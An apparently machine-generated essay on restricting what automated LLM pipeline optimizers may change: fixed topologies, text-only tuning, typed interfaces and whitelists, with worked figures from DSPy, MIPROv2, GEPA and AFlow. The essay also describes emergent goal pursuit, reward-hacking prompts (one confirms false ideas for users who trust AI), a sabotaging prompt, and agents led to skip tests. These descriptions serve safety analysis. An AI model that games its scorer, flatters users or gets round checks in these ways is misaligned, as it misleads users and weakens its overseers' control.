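# Restricting the design space that automated AI pipeline optimizers search

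## What does a pipeline optimizer search, and why limit it?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and by itself it handles one request at a time. Many practical systems, called pipelines, combine several model calls with search tools, databases and ordinary code. Each step in a pipeline is a module, usually one model call with its own instruction. Engineers at first wrote every part of a pipeline by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also built pipeline optimizers, programs that propose versions of a pipeline, run each version on sample tasks, score the results and keep the best. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys 77 works, 39 of which optimize pipelines directly.

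A pipeline optimizer can vary only what its builder allows. The set of pipelines it could return is its design space, which many papers call the search space. A builder who distrusts the optimizer can shrink this set by fixing the layout, approving a short list of parts, or letting the optimizer edit only text. Whether this excludes pipelines that pursue goals of their own, or only makes them less likely, depends first on what is in the set.

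### A pipeline with three modules

Suppose a company answers customers' questions with three modules. *Retrieve* turns the question into a search query and fetches five passages from the help pages. *Draft* reads the question and the passages and writes an answer. *Check* compares the answer with the passages and either releases it or sends it back to *draft*. The builder uses 50 old questions with good answers as the sample tasks.

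An optimizer can vary the wording of an instruction, such as changing the one for *draft* from "answer briefly" to "answer only from the passages and name the page". The builder may also include three worked examples in that instruction and let the optimizer choose them. The optimizer can add modules, such as a step that rewrites unclear questions or a second drafter, or reorder them, for example by running *check* early to throw out useless passages. It can give *draft* tools, such as access to the order database or an email account. It can also change the code that joins the modules, which determines how many retries *draft* gets and whether anything from one customer's case stays in memory for the next.

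Yue and colleagues describe a module by its instruction, context, tools and model, including the settings that control how the model picks its next word. The pipeline's topology is which modules exist, what order they run in and which outputs feed which inputs. Fang, Peng and colleagues also count memory, the messages that agents exchange and the underlying model among the things that optimizers change, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025).

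Even a few choices can produce a large number of pipeline versions. Five candidate wordings for each of three modules make 125 combinations. There are 1,140 ways to choose three examples from a stock of twenty, so the two choices together give 142,500 versions, all with the same three modules in the same order. Scoring one version on 50 questions takes 150 model calls if *check* never sends anything back, so scoring them all would take more than 21 million. If the optimizer may write instructions freely instead of choosing from five, the number of versions is practically unlimited.

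### The formulation

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptFlow*, give the problem its usual form. S is the design space. J is a score that says how well a pipeline W does on a task T. A is the search algorithm, which explores S and uses the scores as feedback. The tasks come from a distribution P, for instance all the questions that customers send. The ideal pipeline is then

W* = arg max over W in S of E[ J(W, T) ], with T drawn from P,

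or in words, the member of S with the highest average score over the tasks that P produces. Nobody can compute this. The builder substitutes an average over sample tasks, and the optimizer tries a small part of S. What it hands back is whichever version A happened to find, and that may be far from W*. With a budget of 300 trials, an optimizer sees about 0.2 percent of the 142,500 versions above.

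A configuration in the design space S is reachable if a given search, with its budget, can find it. S can contain a dangerous pipeline for years without any search returning it. A longer search, a better model to write the proposals, or a different starting point can make that pipeline reachable even if S stays the same.

A builder can put safeguards on any of the three parts. A change to J might subtract points for every email a pipeline sends. A change to A might reduce the budget or require a person to approve each proposal. Restricting the design space changes only S. Of the three safeguards, only this one guarantees that the optimizer won't return a pipeline outside S, however poorly J measures what the builder wants and however long A runs.

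The guarantee depends on a limit on S that also covers what the pipeline may change while it runs. Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template from the structure a pipeline takes in a given run, and their definition of a template includes the set of edits that the system may make to itself. If *check* may add a module halfway through a difficult case, the optimizer can return a harmless three-module layout that turns into a different one during a run.

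### How bounded steps might add up to an agent

Concern about what a set of modest components might become predates pipeline optimizers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a sentence or designing a part. Much writing on AI risk had instead pictured a single agent with a single goal. In Drexler's account, general ability would belong to the whole collection, which need not behave as one agent.

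Part of Drexler's case is that "rational agent" means little. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler points out that a system meets these conditions if it never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. A translator that takes a string and returns a string can have any amount of knowledge about the world and still have no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given.

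Drexler also thinks it would be strange for a collection of AI services to become a single utility maximizer by default. There is no standard way to add up several agents' utilities, and game theory shows that rational agents can settle on outcomes that are worse for all of them than some alternative. One service can propose a plan while another criticizes it. A client can consult one service and ignore its rival, which is impossible with a single agent.

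He also expects optimization to help, though people usually fear it. Tuning a machine for one job strips out what the job does not need, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Optimized components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". His conditions are that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the score penalize resource use and effects outside the task.

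Those conditions matter a good deal for pipeline optimizers because the J in the standard formulation measures how well a pipeline does the task and doesn't penalize side effects unless the builder adds a penalty. If the company's score is the share of customers who mark their question as solved, a version of *draft* that promises refunds will score very well.

Drexler concedes that combinations of services could implement agents of any complexity, and he sees "no bright line" between agents and non-agents. He also concedes that some configurations of stable, well-tested components could behave badly in unexpected ways, and he hopes developers will learn which architectures to avoid. He grants that rational, mind-like systems may be an attractor in the space of possible AI systems, and he thinks the open question is how large its basin of attraction is. In pipeline search, that is a question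 about S and what A can reach in it.

AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned Drexler's model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that combining many bounded modules to do new tasks well is itself a hard problem that requires a broad understanding of the world. A service trained to combine them may then be the dangerous one, because if it has a goal, it can use the modules to reach it. He also pointed to evolution, a semi-random search on an enormous scale. It has produced only one species known to have general intelligence, and the members of that species are individuals who pursue open-ended goals.

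The evolutionary comparison seems to me the weaker half of this argument, since evolution selected organisms for reproduction, while a developer selects for something else. Drexler also answers the other half, arguing that selecting and configuring services is itself a task with a deadline and a cost, so bounded services can do it. Whether bounded parts with a bounded combiner can keep up with a system that works as one agent remains an empirical question. If they can't, a search that rewards results will gradually move away from bounded designs.

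Drexler's readers debated a case with two modules, one that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Both are bounded, but the plan may run for months, and the text passed between the modules preserves its aim. If achieving that aim requires getting more money or hiding information from a supervisor, the plan can include those steps even though neither module has a lasting purpose. Modularity still helps, because the plan passes between the modules as readable text, and a person or program can stop it there. An optimizer that may rewire anything can remove that stopping point, and it will keep the change if pipelines without it score higher.

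Drexler's argument depends on components with stable roles and on people examining the structure, but an optimizer that selects whole pipelines by outcome compares only their total scores. If a version with a planner, a memory and a retry loop handles obstacles better, and the tasks contain obstacles, selection favours that version, and an agent reappears at the level of the system without anyone having designed it. The strength of this pressure depends on the tasks. Zhu and colleagues scored their pipelines on question answering, programming and mathematics benchmarks, where each task ends with an answer and planning beyond it does not raise the score. These searches are weak evidence for or against such agents emerging in longer, messier work.

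### What counts as pursuing a goal

A goal-pursuing configuration is a pipeline that, as a whole, picks actions by their expected effect on an outcome and keeps doing so across steps and when circumstances change. The persistence requirement matters most because almost any fixed behaviour fits some utility function, as Drexler's examples show, so asking whether a pipeline "maximizes" something doesn't help. An observer has to change the circumstances and see whether the pipeline still picks actions by their expected effect on the same outcome.

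Suppose the company's pipeline can now also close tickets and write to customers, and the observer suspects that it works toward closed tickets. Four tests can help check this suspicion without looking inside a model.

1. Change what leads to the outcome. In a test copy, make answered tickets reopen and make merged tickets stay closed. A pipeline with a fixed habit goes on answering. One that picks actions by their effect starts to merge tickets once the results come in.
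2. Block the usual route. Make *retrieve* return errors. Does the pipeline stop, or does it find another way to the same outcome, such as telling customers that the matter is resolved?
3. Interrupt it. Pause the run, insert an unrelated request, and see whether later steps return to the same outcome. Then let the task finish and see whether anything continues.
4. Swap a part. Replace one module with another that does the same job on a different model. If the pursuit survives every such swap, it belongs to the arrangement. If it vanishes with *draft*, the problem was in *draft*.

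The results will vary by degree, as expected if there is no sharp boundary. A thermostat does well on the third test and fails the second.

A pipeline can be extremely capable without pursuing a goal. Drexler's example is machine translation, where more knowledge of the world improves the translation without giving the system a goal beyond it. A pipeline can also be unsafe without pursuing a goal. If *check* approves every answer because of a faulty instruction, the company may send out wrong advice on medicines all day, and the pipeline will make the same mistake whatever the observer changes. That pipeline could easily do more harm than a goal-pursuing one. The two should be treated separately because ordinary testing eventually finds a fault that stays the same, whereas a system that looks for other routes may get around the fix.

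Not every goal-pursuing configuration is bad. A travel pipeline that finds another flight when the first is sold out passes the second test, which is why people would pay for it. Drexler distinguishes between bounded and unbounded goals. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown helps a system only if its goal extends into the future, and is wasted effort for a task of limited scope and duration. The configurations to worry about are therefore those that pursue an outcome nobody asked for, or keep pursuing a legitimate one beyond the limits of the task.

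### Four limits on the space

Builders restrict S in four main ways, often several at once. In the table, an operator is a ready-made building block such as "generate", "review" or "ensemble" (which merges several answers into one). A whitelist is a closed list of the modules, operators or tools a pipeline may use. A signature declares a module's inputs and outputs with their types. A tunable artifact is any part the optimizer may change.

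| Limit | What it freezes | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed topology | Which modules exist, their order, and which outputs feed which inputs | Instructions and examples; often the choice of model and tools |
| Whitelist | The kinds of step and the outside actions available | Which listed items appear, how often and in what order; usually their instructions |
| Typed signatures | The form of what passes between modules, and so which modules fit together | The content of each field, and how a module arrives at it |
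| Text as the only tunable artifact | Code, wiring, tools and model | Any wording at all in the instructions and examples |

In the company's pipeline, a fixed topology guarantees that *check* runs after *draft*, but an optimizer that may rewrite *check*'s instruction can still turn it into a step that approves everything. If the whitelist omits the email tool, no version sends email. With six operators on the whitelist and at most four steps per chain, there are 1,554 possible chains, few enough for a program to enumerate, though the wording within each chain can still vary. A signature can require *check* to return only "yes" or "no". Drexler's translator also has a signature, string to string, but it rules out almost nothing.

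The limits therefore partly cover one another's gaps, and a builder who adopts only one should know which column of the table it leaves uncovered.

### The cheaper reason

Most builders who narrow a design space probably do it to save money. When an optimizer can write a pipeline as free code, many of its proposals are broken. Some crash at once, which costs little. Others run to the end despite a module that reads the wrong field or a loop that repeats the same call, and the builder pays for a full round of scoring before finding out that they are useless. Yue and colleagues note that some systems represent pipelines as explicit graphs with typed operators or constrained schemas, especially when a pipeline has to be valid and able to run. A program can reject a malformed graph before anyone pays for a trial.

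Searches over pipelines written as code can also struggle to converge. Zhu and colleagues report this problem in ADAS, an earlier system whose coarse changes accumulate redundant context and complexity. They find that AFlow, which uses a tree search, does better in this respect, but they think its early pruning can discard more expressive candidates. Their own method keeps the design space wide and changes how it is searched. It groups the tasks into clusters and revises the pipeline separately for each one, stopping when a revision brings no more than a trivial gain. Then it merges the lessons into one shared starting pipeline. The written feedback that guides the revisions can propose changes of topology that a fixed layout would forbid, such as "we could add a self-reflection module".

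The same paper notes that narrowing S to a fixed graph limits how flexible a pipeline can be. A builder who narrowed the space only to cut search costs should widen it whenever they can afford to search the extra candidates, and search does get cheaper as models write working code more reliably. A builder who narrowed it for safety has no such reason to widen it, and may not notice that a colleague who narrowed it for cost has already done so.

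## What can an optimizer change when only the text is tunable?

When only the text is tunable, the code fixes what runs and in what order, and the tuned text affects how each module does its job. How much this restricts the optimizer depends on where the candidate texts come from and what processes them.

### A program with fixed code

DSPy is an open-source Python framework that separates a pipeline's prompts from its code. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (*DSPy*, 2023) built it around signatures, which are lines a programmer writes such as "context, question -> answer". DSPy turns the signature into a prompt, adds any worked examples it has stored for that module, calls the model and extracts the answer from the reply.

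One of their programs answers questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It has two language-model modules: *Generate query* reads the question and the passages collected so far and writes a search query, and *Generate answer* reads the question and all the passages and writes the answer. The code runs the query module and the search tool twice, collecting the passages from each search, then calls the answer module once.

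An optimizer limited to text can edit four things in this program:

- the instruction for *generate query*;
- the worked examples for *generate query*, each with a question, some passages, a line of reasoning and a good query;
- the instruction for *generate answer*;
- the worked examples for *generate answer*.

The optimizer cannot change anything else. Rewording these texts cannot add a third search or give the answer module a tool. The query module can affect the answer only through the passages its queries retrieve, because the code passes nothing else from one module to the other.

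Text alone can still change a good deal about how a module works. Khattab and colleagues also tuned a program with a single module, "question -> answer", on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without examples, GPT-3.5 solved 24 percent of the development problems. The optimizer then ran the program on training problems and put the runs that ended in the right number into the prompt as examples. This raised the score to 44 percent. A second round, which took its examples from runs of the improved program, raised it to 64.7 percent.

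When the researchers read the tuned prompts, they found that the examples let the model work through the problem inside the answer field. The metric allowed this because it checked only the final number. The module had gained a reasoning step without any change to its code or signature.

DSPy does not by itself restrict optimizers to changing these texts. Khattab and colleagues also let optimizers choose the model or fine-tune its weights. One optimizer replaces the program with several copies that run in parallel and vote on the answer. On the Wikipedia questions with GPT-3.5, the program with tuned examples scored 48.7 percent in development tests, and the voting version scored 54.7 percent. A builder who wants only text to change has to pick an optimizer that leaves the code alone.

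### MIPROv2 and the finite menu

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the optimizer MIPRO. MIPROv2, the version in wide use, follows the same three steps.

1. Collect examples. The optimizer runs the program on training questions. Whenever the final output scores above a threshold, it saves what went into and came out of each module as a possible worked example. It groups these into sets, several for each module.
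2. Propose instructions. A language model receives a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's control flow and some of the saved examples. It writes several candidate instructions for each module.
3. Search over combinations. The optimizer picks one instruction and one example set for each module, runs the program on a small random batch of questions and records the score. A statistical model estimates from these scores which choices help, and steers the next pick. From time to time the optimizer scores the most promising combinations on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of them.

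The optimizer uses a statistical model because only the final output is scored. If the answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the query or the answer module was at fault, so the optimizer has to infer this from many combinations. With Llama3-8B, a small open model, MIPRO beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13 percent in accuracy. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples often brought the largest gains, while instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules.

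MIPRO writes no new text after the second step. The MIPRO paper calls this a shortcoming because the search results cannot be used to improve the proposals, but it is probably the method's most useful property for a builder who wants a narrow search space.

Suppose the optimizer prepares 10 instructions and 10 example sets for each module. That gives 100 combinations per module, and 100 × 100 = 10,000 versions of a two-module program. All of these versions are assembled from 20 instructions and 20 example sets, so the builder can pause the optimizer before the third step, read those 40 pieces and delete any that look wrong. The search then cannot return a version that contains a deleted piece, however well that version would have scored.

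The number of possible program versions grows much faster than the number of instructions and example sets they are built from. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 example sets per module. With two modules, those 72 pieces can be combined into 104,976 versions. One of their test programs has four modules, so its 144 pieces make about 11 billion versions. MIPROv2 used 6,926 runs on that program, so it tried less than one version in a million, even if it never repeated one.

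Approving each instruction and example set separately does not guarantee that every combination will work. An instruction that makes the query module terse may be fine with most example sets but useless with one. A program can list all the combinations, but finding out how they behave requires running them.

The instructions on the menu also come from an unrestricted source. A language model may write any instruction in the second step, so the space becomes finite only once the model has proposed them. The examples have a different weakness, which is that the optimizer assumes every step of a run with a high final score was correct. If the query module searched for the wrong thing and the answer module guessed correctly anyway, the optimizer puts the bad query on the menu as an example to imitate.

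### GEPA and open text

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared MIPROv2 with GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original program, then writes new instructions by repeating the following steps until its budget runs out.

1. Select a version from the pool. GEPA keeps a score for every version on every validation question. It sets aside any version that another one matches or beats throughout, and picks at random among those that hold the top score on at least one question. A version that leads on more questions has a better chance.
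2. Run it on three training questions. GEPA records what each module read, reasoned and wrote, and collects feedback in words as well as a score. The feedback might be a compiler error, a list of the instructions that the answer broke, or the names of the documents that the search missed.
3. Rewrite one instruction. GEPA takes the modules in turn. A language model reads the current instruction, the records and the feedback, and writes a replacement. Its own prompt asks it to include any specialized facts about the task, since the module may not have them later.
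4. Test the result. GEPA runs the new version on the same three questions. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation questions.

The set in the first step is a Pareto set, the versions that no other version beats in every respect. Keeping this set stops the search from refining only one early favourite. When Agrawal and colleagues always refined the best version instead, with everything else the same, the average gain over four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. Both runs had the same design space, so the selection rule alone determined which part of it the search could reach.

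GEPA can also merge two versions of a pipeline that share an ancestor but have different improved modules. It takes the improved instruction for each module and tests the combination. The conditions for a merge are strict, and the researchers allowed at most five per run.

Instructions grow much longer during optimization. In one question-answering program, the module that writes the second search query started with a one-line instruction naming its input and output fields. GEPA's replacement is about a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the new query should target the missing information. For instance, if the first summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

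In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA*, report results on six tasks. GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights, by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer runs. It beat MIPROv2 by over 10 points, for example by 12 on the AIME-2025 mathematics competition. The 2025 version has the scores behind these figures for Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

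| Task | What the program does | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | Follows exact instructions about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Finds the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Gets help from an outside model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
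| AIME-2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 points on its best tasks, but by about 7 points on average, both here and with GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model. On AIME-2025, GEPA led by 12 points, but 7 of those came from MIPROv2 making the program worse than it was untuned. GRPO did better than either prompt optimizer on that test, which has only 30 problems. The general finding still looks solid, since GEPA had the highest score of the four on the other five tasks.

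PUPA's score measures answer quality and penalizes leaks of personal data, which is the sort of penalty for side effects that Drexler wanted. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the score from 78.6 to 94.5. An optimizer that can edit only instructions can improve safety too, if the score includes it.

The searches are cheap, with GEPA's runs on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini costing $86. The tuned text also carries over to other models. Instructions that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by tuning on GPT-4.1 mini directly. Replacing a pipeline's model therefore does not reliably undo the effects of prompt tuning.

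GEPA's design space is much larger than a menu. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word pieces that models read, there are 10^1000 possible instructions of 200 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. A cap on length makes the space finite, but we learn little from it about what the space contains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behaviour. A one-line instruction can change a module's behaviour far more than a long addition does.

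An open instruction can also add structure within a single call. GEPA could tell the *draft* module in the customer-service pipeline to write three answers, criticize each and send the best, without changing the pipeline's diagram. Theorists have shown that an idealized model can do any computation a computer can, given the right prompt.

When only the text is tunable, an optimizer may therefore be choosing from a 40-piece menu that somebody has read, or from nearly any instruction a language model can write. A builder using GEPA can get closer to the first case by collecting the instructions it has produced, reading them, and letting a second search combine only those that pass review. This gives up GEPA's main advantage, because later rewrites can no longer respond to what the search has found.

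### When the text is a program

In February 2026, GEPA's developers released a more general interface, and a conference paper about it followed in May. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many things people want to improve are strings. The user supplies a starting string and an evaluator, a function that scores a string and can also return diagnostics. A language model reads the diagnostics and writes a better string. By default, the interface uses GEPA's search with some additions, such as a step that repairs badly formatted code before scoring.

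They used it to tune an agent for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The string was the agent's entire source code, including its control flow, helper functions and prompts. The starting version had ten lines and made one model call. The final version had more than 300 lines and four stages. It looked for the rule, had the model write code to apply it, ran that code to check it, tried up to two repairs, and fell back on asking the model directly. Gemini 3 Flash both rewrote the agent and served as the model inside it. Accuracy on test puzzles rose from 32.5 to 89.5 percent, and the search cost about $145.

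Judged by the type of data it edits, this optimizer changes only text, exactly as MIPROv2 does. Nothing in the data marks the difference. In the quick-start code for GEPA, the thing to be tuned is a set of named strings with one entry, "system_prompt", and the name is only a label. What limits the optimizer is whatever reads the string next. Four of the *optimize_anything* experiments show how far this can vary:

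| Tuned text | What reads it | What tuning can change |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for competition mathematics | A model that returns an answer | How the model reasons and presents its answer |
| A prompt for writing graphics-card programs | A model, and then a compiler that runs what it wrote | Which programs run |
| Notes on a software project | A coding agent that can call tools and edit files | What the agent does to the project |
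| An agent's source code | A Python interpreter | Nearly everything, including the number of model calls and the tools they use |

The second and third rows are easy to miss because their tuned text is ordinary English, which any "instructions only" rule would allow. The notes raised one coding agent's success rate from 79.3 to 98.3 percent on tasks in a search library. Such notes can also lead the agent to skip the tests or edit a settings file, if its tools permit it. In the program for graphics cards, an optimizer that may change only the prompt still influences code that the machine then runs.

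A text-only limit therefore needs to specify what receives the text as well as which text the optimizer may edit. Letting the optimizer "edit strings" restricts nothing, because source code is a string. A limit that does restrict it is "The optimizer may edit the instruction of *draft*, whose output goes to a customer as plain text." If any module's output goes to an interpreter, a database or a shell, the limit is no stronger than the sandbox and permissions around that system.

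Feedback also affects how quickly a search improves. Agrawal and colleagues ran one search in which the evaluator returned separate scores for several aspects of the answer, and another in which it returned only the total. The search reached a given validation score in about 100 runs with separate scores and about 600 with only the total. A builder who adds better error messages makes more of the design space reachable without enlarging it.

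### What people find when they read tuned prompts

A builder can't list every possible instruction but can read the one the optimizer returns, which they can't do with tuned weights. GEPA's prompts are fairly easy to review because they mostly state rules in sentences and were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. MIPROv2's prompts are mostly worked examples, which are harder to review because the rule they illustrate is unstated. For example, eight sample answers might all use a phrase that the scoring model rates highly, and none would look odd on its own.

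The best evidence on readability concerns reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with deliberate flaws. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. In another, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the score rewarded agreeing with users whose stored history showed they trusted AI advice. In the last, a model linked words into chains and criticized its own work, and a grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the model's score.

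They then compared GEPA-tuned prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same scores. When a GEPA prompt caused frequent hacking, it usually described the hack in plain English. At similar rates of hacking, models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their written reasoning. One GEPA prompt for the simulated users contained instructions to check the stored history, classify the user as a "skeptic" or "believer", and then debunk the idea for the skeptic and confirm it for the believer.

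A language model could also remove the hack by deleting the parts of the prompt that described it and keeping the rest. Hacking generally went down and performance on the real task improved, since the prompts also contained honest advice about finding good answers. Another procedure cut the parts of a prompt that did not contribute to the score, so that there was less to read.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts because the researchers picked environments in which a model can hack without reasoning about it, and so has little to write down. Biddulph lists further limits in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post about the work. In two of the three environments, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so some strategies may be hard to put into words. A hack that the model already performs without being told may not appear in the prompt. In an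 early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any tuning, so the researchers had to reword the task to get a model that started out honest. Some cleaned prompts kept harmless-looking remnants that still caused a little hacking.

That last problem is more general, because people can read an instruction correctly and still misjudge its effect. Wahi reports that one prompt rewrite in a production system raised the share of the system's explanations that a scoring model passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used words that the scoring model tended to pass, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. A reviewer who looked only at the text would have seen advice about wording. In another incident, wrong labels in the data led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules, which a reviewer can catch only by comparing the new version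 with the old one.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for instructions that made GPT-5 mini do worse on AIME-2025, while still requiring the instructions to describe the task properly. The resulting prompt asks for an answer in a set format and mentions in passing that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent, and the model ended most of its replies with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. A reviewer would find the trivia odd but would be unlikely to predict a 66-point drop. GEPA's best prompts are in the same search space, and reversing the score led the search to this one instead.

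Reading a prompt works best for finding bad instructions that say what they do. Somebody still has to run the pipeline on cases that the optimizer's score does not cover. Wahi notes that one misleading line in a fixed prompt affects every later input it applies to. However, people can also compare versions of a fixed prompt and go back to an old one. The paper on *PrefPO*, another prompt optimizer, treats readable and maintainable prompts as a separate goal, called "prompt hygiene", because accuracy on the task does not guarantee them.

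GCG, which uses a model's gradients to choose tokens, can find unreadable, random-looking strings that change what the model does. Biddulph does not expect such strings from GEPA, where a language model writes the text, unless someone trains that model to write them. A builder can therefore keep most unreadable text out of the search space by controlling what writes the candidates. So far, no wholly unreadable prompt has turned up in three small environments, but none of those tested a pipeline in which one module's tuned text shapes what the next module reads.

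## What do typed interfaces and whitelists of modules and tools rule out?

Even when one module's tuned text affects what the next module reads, the builder can limit the messages between them with a typed interface and limit what the pipeline contains with a whitelist. An ordinary program can check both limits, for example by testing whether a reply is one of four words or whether a module's name is on the list. What these limits rule out depends on whether a program checks them and on what the whitelisted modules and tools can do.

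### Types that hint and types that bind

In DSPy as Khattab and colleagues first described it, a signature could declare that *check* returns "yes" or "no", but this was only guidance for the model. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) describes signatures as hints that "softly shape" a model's behaviour. The model usually complies, but if it replies "mostly, but the refund date is wrong", the signature doesn't stop that reply from reaching the next module.

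An enforced type puts a parser between the two modules, a small program that accepts a reply only if it has the declared form. Singhvi and colleagues tested the effect of such checks on a pipeline that wrote quizzes in JSON, a strict format for structured data. Without checks, 37.6 percent of the quizzes were well formed. When the pipeline checked each quiz and retried the failures, 98.8 percent were. Newer models probably follow formats better, but an optimizer that tries thousands of instructions may well find one that leads them to break the format.

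A check also needs a rule for what happens when retries run out. Singhvi and colleagues built two kinds, called Assert and Suggest. Both send a faulty reply back to the module with an error message, up to R times. After that, a failed Assert stops the pipeline, while a failed Suggest logs a warning and lets the pipeline continue with the faulty reply. Only Assert excludes anything, because under Suggest any string can still come through as *check*'s verdict, though less often.

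A builder who wants high scores has a reason to choose Suggest, because a halted pipeline produces no answer. Singhvi and colleagues used two Suggests in a program that answers questions needing several searches. They asked for queries shorter than 100 characters and different from earlier ones, and final-answer accuracy rose by 3.4 to 14.4 percent.

The same checks help with a weakness of optimizers such as MIPROv2, which treat every step of a high-scoring run as correct. If the optimizer applies the checks to each step while collecting worked examples, it won't take any from a run that still breaks a hard rule after its retries.

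A parser looks only at form. If *check* returns "yes" for a wrong answer, the reply has the right type and goes through.

### How much a field can carry

A field that allows N values can carry at most log₂ N bits per call. A field with four allowed labels carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Free text of 500 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry up to 500 × log₂ 50,000, or about 7,800 bits.

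| Field | Allowed values | Most bits per call |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of four labels | 4 | 2 |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Ten-digit order number | 10 billion | 33 |
| 500 free tokens | 50,000^500 | about 7,800 |

The last figure is an upper limit, since sensible text carries much less information. A free-text field still has room for a detailed plan, unlike a field with four labels. In the two-module case that Drexler's readers debated, one module writes a plan and another carries it out. If the planner could send only one of four labels per call, it would need 3,900 calls to send as many bits as one free-text message can hold, and the executor would need somewhere to store the labels.

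A label with four possible values limits how much the planner can tell the executor, but not how much the label can change what the executor does. If the optimizer tunes both modules' instructions, it can write four complete plans into the executor's instruction and have the planner pick one with the label. The restriction still helps the builder, because these plans are fixed and a person can read them before the pipeline runs, whereas with a free-text field the planner writes its plan during the run.

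Types also limit which modules fit together. Suppose *retrieve* takes a question and returns passages, *draft* takes passages and returns an answer, and *check* takes an answer and returns a verdict. There are 27 ways to chain three steps from these modules, allowing repeats. If every module reads and writes plain strings, all 27 will run. If a program enforces the types, only the chain *retrieve*, *draft*, *check* will run, so an optimizer can't drop *check* from a three-step chain or place it anywhere but last.

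### AFlow and the free-form operator

Operators came into wide use in pipeline search with AFlow, the tree-search system that Zhu and colleagues compared with ADAS. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFLOW*, fix each module's model, output format and temperature (which controls how random the output is). AFlow searches over prompts and over the wiring, which it represents as Python code. To make this space easier to search, it provides seven operators:

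- *Generate* writes an answer or some code.
- *Format* puts an answer into the required form.
- *Review and Revise* criticizes an answer and rewrites it.
- *Ensemble* compares several answers and selects one.
- *Test* runs code on test cases and asks a model to repair failures.
- *Programmer* writes a Python program, runs it and returns the output.
- *Custom* calls the model with whatever instruction the optimizer has written.

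The search builds a tree in which each node is a complete pipeline.

1. Start with a blank template. AFlow runs it five times on a fifth of the data and keeps the questions on which its scores vary most.
2. Choose a parent from among the best pipelines so far and the blank template.
3. Ask a language model for a new version. The model reads the parent's code, the earlier changes to it and their results, and logs of its answers. It then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.
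4. Run the new version five times on the selected questions and take the average score.
5. Record with the parent whether the change helped, and return to step 2. The search stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the leading pipelines stop improving.

In step 2, the chance of choosing candidate i out of n is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where sᵢ is the candidate's score, s_max is the highest score, and α sets how strongly scores count. The first term gives every candidate an equal share of λ. With λ = 0.2 and four candidates, even the worst has at least a 5 percent chance in each round. Because the blank template is always a candidate, the search can start afresh at any time, which makes more of the design space reachable than if it only refined its leaders.

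With GPT-4o mini running the pipelines, AFlow averaged 80.3 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 72.8 for a single call to the same model and 67.2 for ADAS. Its best pipeline for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, writes three solutions, picks one, tests it and tries one repair if the test fails. These scores measure accuracy. Other researchers have tested whether pipelines optimized by AFlow are also safe.

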